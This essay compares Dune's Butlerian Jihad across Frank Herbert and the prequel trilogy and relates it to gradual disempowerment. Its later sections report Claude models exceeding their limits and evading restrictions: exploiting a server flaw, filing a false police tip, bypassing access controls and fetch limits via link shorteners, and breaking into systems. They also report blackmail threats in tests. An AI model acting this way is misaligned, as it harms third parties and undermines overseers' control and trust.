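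Leto II, Paul's son, is the best witness because he carries his ancestors' memories, while Irulan may be relying on legend. He says the target of the Jihad was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines" and explains that humans had set the machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the selfhood they need to make judgments. He also relives a wartime sermon in which a preacher calls for removing whatever "destroy[s] us as humans" and insists that humans must set their own guidelines. Branwen doubts that anyone facing extermination would talk like this. Herbert and Anderson gave Rell Arkov a very similar line about guidelines at the League's charter meeting, about a thousand years before the Jihad.

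Branwen's argument about Leto's aunt Alia is weaker. Alia has ancestral memories too, yet she wishes for a compliant machine to replace her human adviser and reflects that "You could never distrust a machine". Branwen argues that nobody who remembered Omnius could think so. But the Old Empire's machines in the trilogy were obedient until Barbarossa changed them, and a person could remember Omnius and still want one of those, though it is harder to explain why she would say "never".

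The machines in Frank Herbert's version may still have been more than tools. His glossary calls the Jihad a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", and Leto's "as much as" still includes the machines as a target. Frank Herbert also imagined machines hunting people to extinction. In *God Emperor of Dune*, a vision shows humans cowering in burrows as "seeking machines" come closer, but he set that scene in a future that Leto is trying to prevent, not in the distant past.

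Frank Herbert dismissed the idea that real computers would defeat human intelligence. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, his guide to home computers, he called it a scare story and wrote, "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen". He blamed the way people use their tools and "the beliefs we invest in them", and questioned the power structures that had grown up around computers.

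A novelist can write about things he considers impossible, so the guide isn't proof of what happened in his fictional past. He also wrote it long before modern AI, for people nervous about buying their first computer. Still, his complaint in the guide is close to Mohiam's, which makes it unlikely that he meant the Jihad as a forecast of a machine takeover. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* traces the war, much as Branwen does, to an overreliance on machines that produced a ruling elite.

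### Are the Titans "men with machines"?

The Titans offer a partial defense of the trilogy, because they use machines to enslave other humans, as Mohiam describes, before Omnius exists. Tlaloc's complaint about technology also parallels the disappointed hope of freedom in Mohiam's account. Branwen would have much less to object to if the backstory had stopped at the Titans' first century in power.

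The match is not exact, however. Mohiam says that people gave up their thinking, and she implies that this let others enslave them. Presumably, whoever controls the machines that everyone consults can control what everyone does. But the Old Empire's citizens may have given up only their chores, and the Titans conquered them by force. A robot army could have beaten poorly defended people even if they did all their own thinking.

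A bigger difficulty is that the Titans are no longer in charge when the Jihad begins. They have been Omnius's subordinates for a thousand years, and the humans are fighting a network that keeps slaves and kills them. The Titans therefore help to explain how humanity lost its freedom, but they don't answer Branwen's question about what the Jihad was for.

This changes why people fought the war. People will destroy machines that are killing them simply to survive, but to destroy machines that are still useful, they must believe that using them is wrong. Branwen points out that Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader in the later novels, attributes the Jihad to "mob motivation", which makes more sense for an ideological revolt than for self-defense.

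The two versions might be compatible if Mohiam, who lives ten thousand years after the war, knows only part of the story. But it would be strange for the Bene Gesserit to remember a century of the Titans and forget a thousand years of Omnius. A defender of the prequels might rightly say that the objection applies mainly to the Omnius stage, but that stage includes the whole war.

### What Brian Herbert has said about real AI

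Brian Herbert seems to have said very little in public about real AI. He praised his father's "predictive qualities" to Neuman in 2009, but in response to a question about the Middle East. In *Reflections on Arrakis* in 2015, David Weiner asked him which contemporary issues his own Dune books reflect. He named finite resources, politics, religion and women, but not AI, although he had just mentioned the robot Erasmus as one of his favorite characters to write about.

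His "beware of thinking machines", from the 2018 Science Fiction Book Club interview, comes closer, but he was describing his father's message. In Middletown Public Library's *INTERVIEW Brian Herbert* (2019), the interviewer asked whether Frank Herbert would give modern readers the same warning. Brian Herbert said his father would issue "the same warnings, and more", then talked about the violence committed by men.

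Brian Herbert's most relevant remark is in a WIRED interview given before Denis Villeneuve's first *Dune* film came out in 2021. When asked whether he saw the influence of *Dune* on technology, he recalled his father wondering what would happen if "computers were running everything and they enslaved us", and called him prescient. This contradicts Branwen, who thinks Frank Herbert imagined people enslaving other people. Brian Herbert knew his father and has read his papers, so his recollection is some evidence of what his father thought. But it was a passing comment, made nearly two decades after he and Anderson had published their own story about computers that enslave humanity, and he may have confused his father's idea with theirs.

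He also told WIRED that his father thought of modern life as a "light switch society" and liked to ask what people would do if they lost access to their technology. Frank Herbert taught a class on utopias and dystopias at the University of Washington and took his students camping to show them how to live off the land. This worry about dependence applies more to the Old Empire than to Omnius.

All these interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Brian Herbert may well have formed stronger opinions since. Readers can't infer his views from the trilogy. Sister Becca's line about humanity's death warrant, for example, is spoken by a character, and Anderson may have written it.

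### The Old Empire and gradual disempowerment

The AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society as AI replaces them, even without a Barbarossa or an Omnius and even if no machine ever tries to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, companies and states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to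 influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.

The Old Empire resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose their say over where society is going. Irulan never explains how people "ceased to think", but their paper suggests how it might have happened. When people expect a machine to take over a task soon, they have less reason to learn it. They become worse at it, which makes the machine more necessary. Over many generations, even energetic people could lose most of their skills this way.

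Irulan blames the loss of control on a lack of ambition, while Kulveit and colleagues mainly blame competition. A company that has humans check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may go out of business. Ambitious people would hand over control sooner than lazy ones, because they have more to gain from winning. In that case, Tlaloc's speeches would not have helped, even if the crowds had listened. Competitors would have to agree to hold back, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The prologue doesn't mention competition inside the Old Empire, so it is a better illustration of the result they fear than of how they expect it to happen.

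Their argument about states fits the Titans better. Even dictators have usually needed some popular support, but the Titans had machines to fight and govern for them. They became independent of the population by conquering it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think an ordinary government could reach the same independence through a series of decisions that each seem sensible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose influence. In the Old Empire, civilization stagnated and people grew passive anyway. A fictional society can't answer the objection, but it suggests a case to consider, in which people come to depend on machines that have stopped improving.

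### Omnius and models that work around restrictions

Omnius cannot directly harm the Titans, so it sends them into a battle where human soldiers might kill them. Real AI models have also found ways around restrictions, though for more ordinary reasons.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It reached data behind a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The link shorteners are the closest parallel to Omnius's trick, since both restrictions blocked one route and left another open.

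The motives are very different. Omnius hopes that a Titan will die, while Claude was trying to finish a task. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when Claude cannot complete a task as given, in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The company had used similar terms for more serious incidents that summer, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A model like this can do damage without seeking power if it gives too much weight to its task and too little to everything else.

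The real cases are also far smaller in scale. Omnius took every planet the Titans ruled, while Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. In one, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

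The human side of these incidents is more like the novels. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. The summer break-ins that Anthropic reported happened after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment and accidentally gave the models internet access. Xerxes makes a similar error in the Czech translation, where he hands over excessive access rights. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions online.

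Anthropic could take the access back, an option the Titans lost once the network seized Xerxes's planet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The case against using the novels as a guide

In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, Pethokoukis (2026) wishes *Dune* had a smaller place in AI politics. He cites Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that Frank Herbert "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence", and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. He finds it more worrying that "Butlerian Jihadist" was the online alias of a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

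Pethokoukis recommends Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels instead. In them, the scientist Hari Seldon uses mathematics to predict a series of crises during the fall of a galactic civilization. Each crisis looks fatal, but deeper forces are already leading toward recovery, and the main danger is that frightened people will do something rash. Pethokoukis thinks America is in a similar position after two decades of slow growth, and that AI could help it recover if people stay calm.

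Pethokoukis is right that frightening stories can encourage bad decisions, though an alias doesn't prove that *Dune* inspired an attack. But *Foundation* is no better as evidence. Seldon's predictions work because Asimov decided they would, and nobody has comparable mathematics for AI. If the danger is real, carrying on as normal could be the rash choice. The Old Empire also fits his argument poorly, since it had intelligent machines everywhere and still stagnated.

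People can also use the same novel to support different policies. Musk used it to argue for limits on AI. Michael Cuenco, in Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I*, drew from it the principles for an aggressive campaign to control technology, though he doesn't want society to reject technology altogether. Duncan, who begins with Mohiam's line, warns that a few companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of it. They disagree about real companies and machines, so the novel can't be used to determine who is right.

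In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that science-fiction scenarios of AI disaster mostly express fear and don't point to realistic changes in policy. He calls the habit of imagining AI disasters this way the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. He represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI training, so he is not defending the industry. He also accepts that AI systems could plausibly hack their way out of their containers.

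The trilogy is also limited as evidence because it needed a plot. Thousands of people each handing over a little more work would be hard to dramatize, so Herbert and Anderson wrote Barbarossa and Xerxes. Readers can't learn from the story whether AI would develop an ambition to conquer by itself, because a character gives it that ambition.

A plot also needs heroes with a chance of winning, and this makes the books too reassuring in places. Omnius goes almost a century without a major attack on the League, and its own update ships spread Vorian's virus. A real AI capable of conquering most of humanity might not give its enemies so much time or such an easy way to infect it.

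Barbarossa chose which human characteristics to give his machines, but a real model trained on huge amounts of human writing can absorb some that nobody chose, possibly including bad ones. Claude made blackmail threats in tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic says it has removed the behavior from newer models, and it hasn't blamed any particular book. If its explanation is correct, stories about hostile machines can influence real ones even when the stories are poor predictions.
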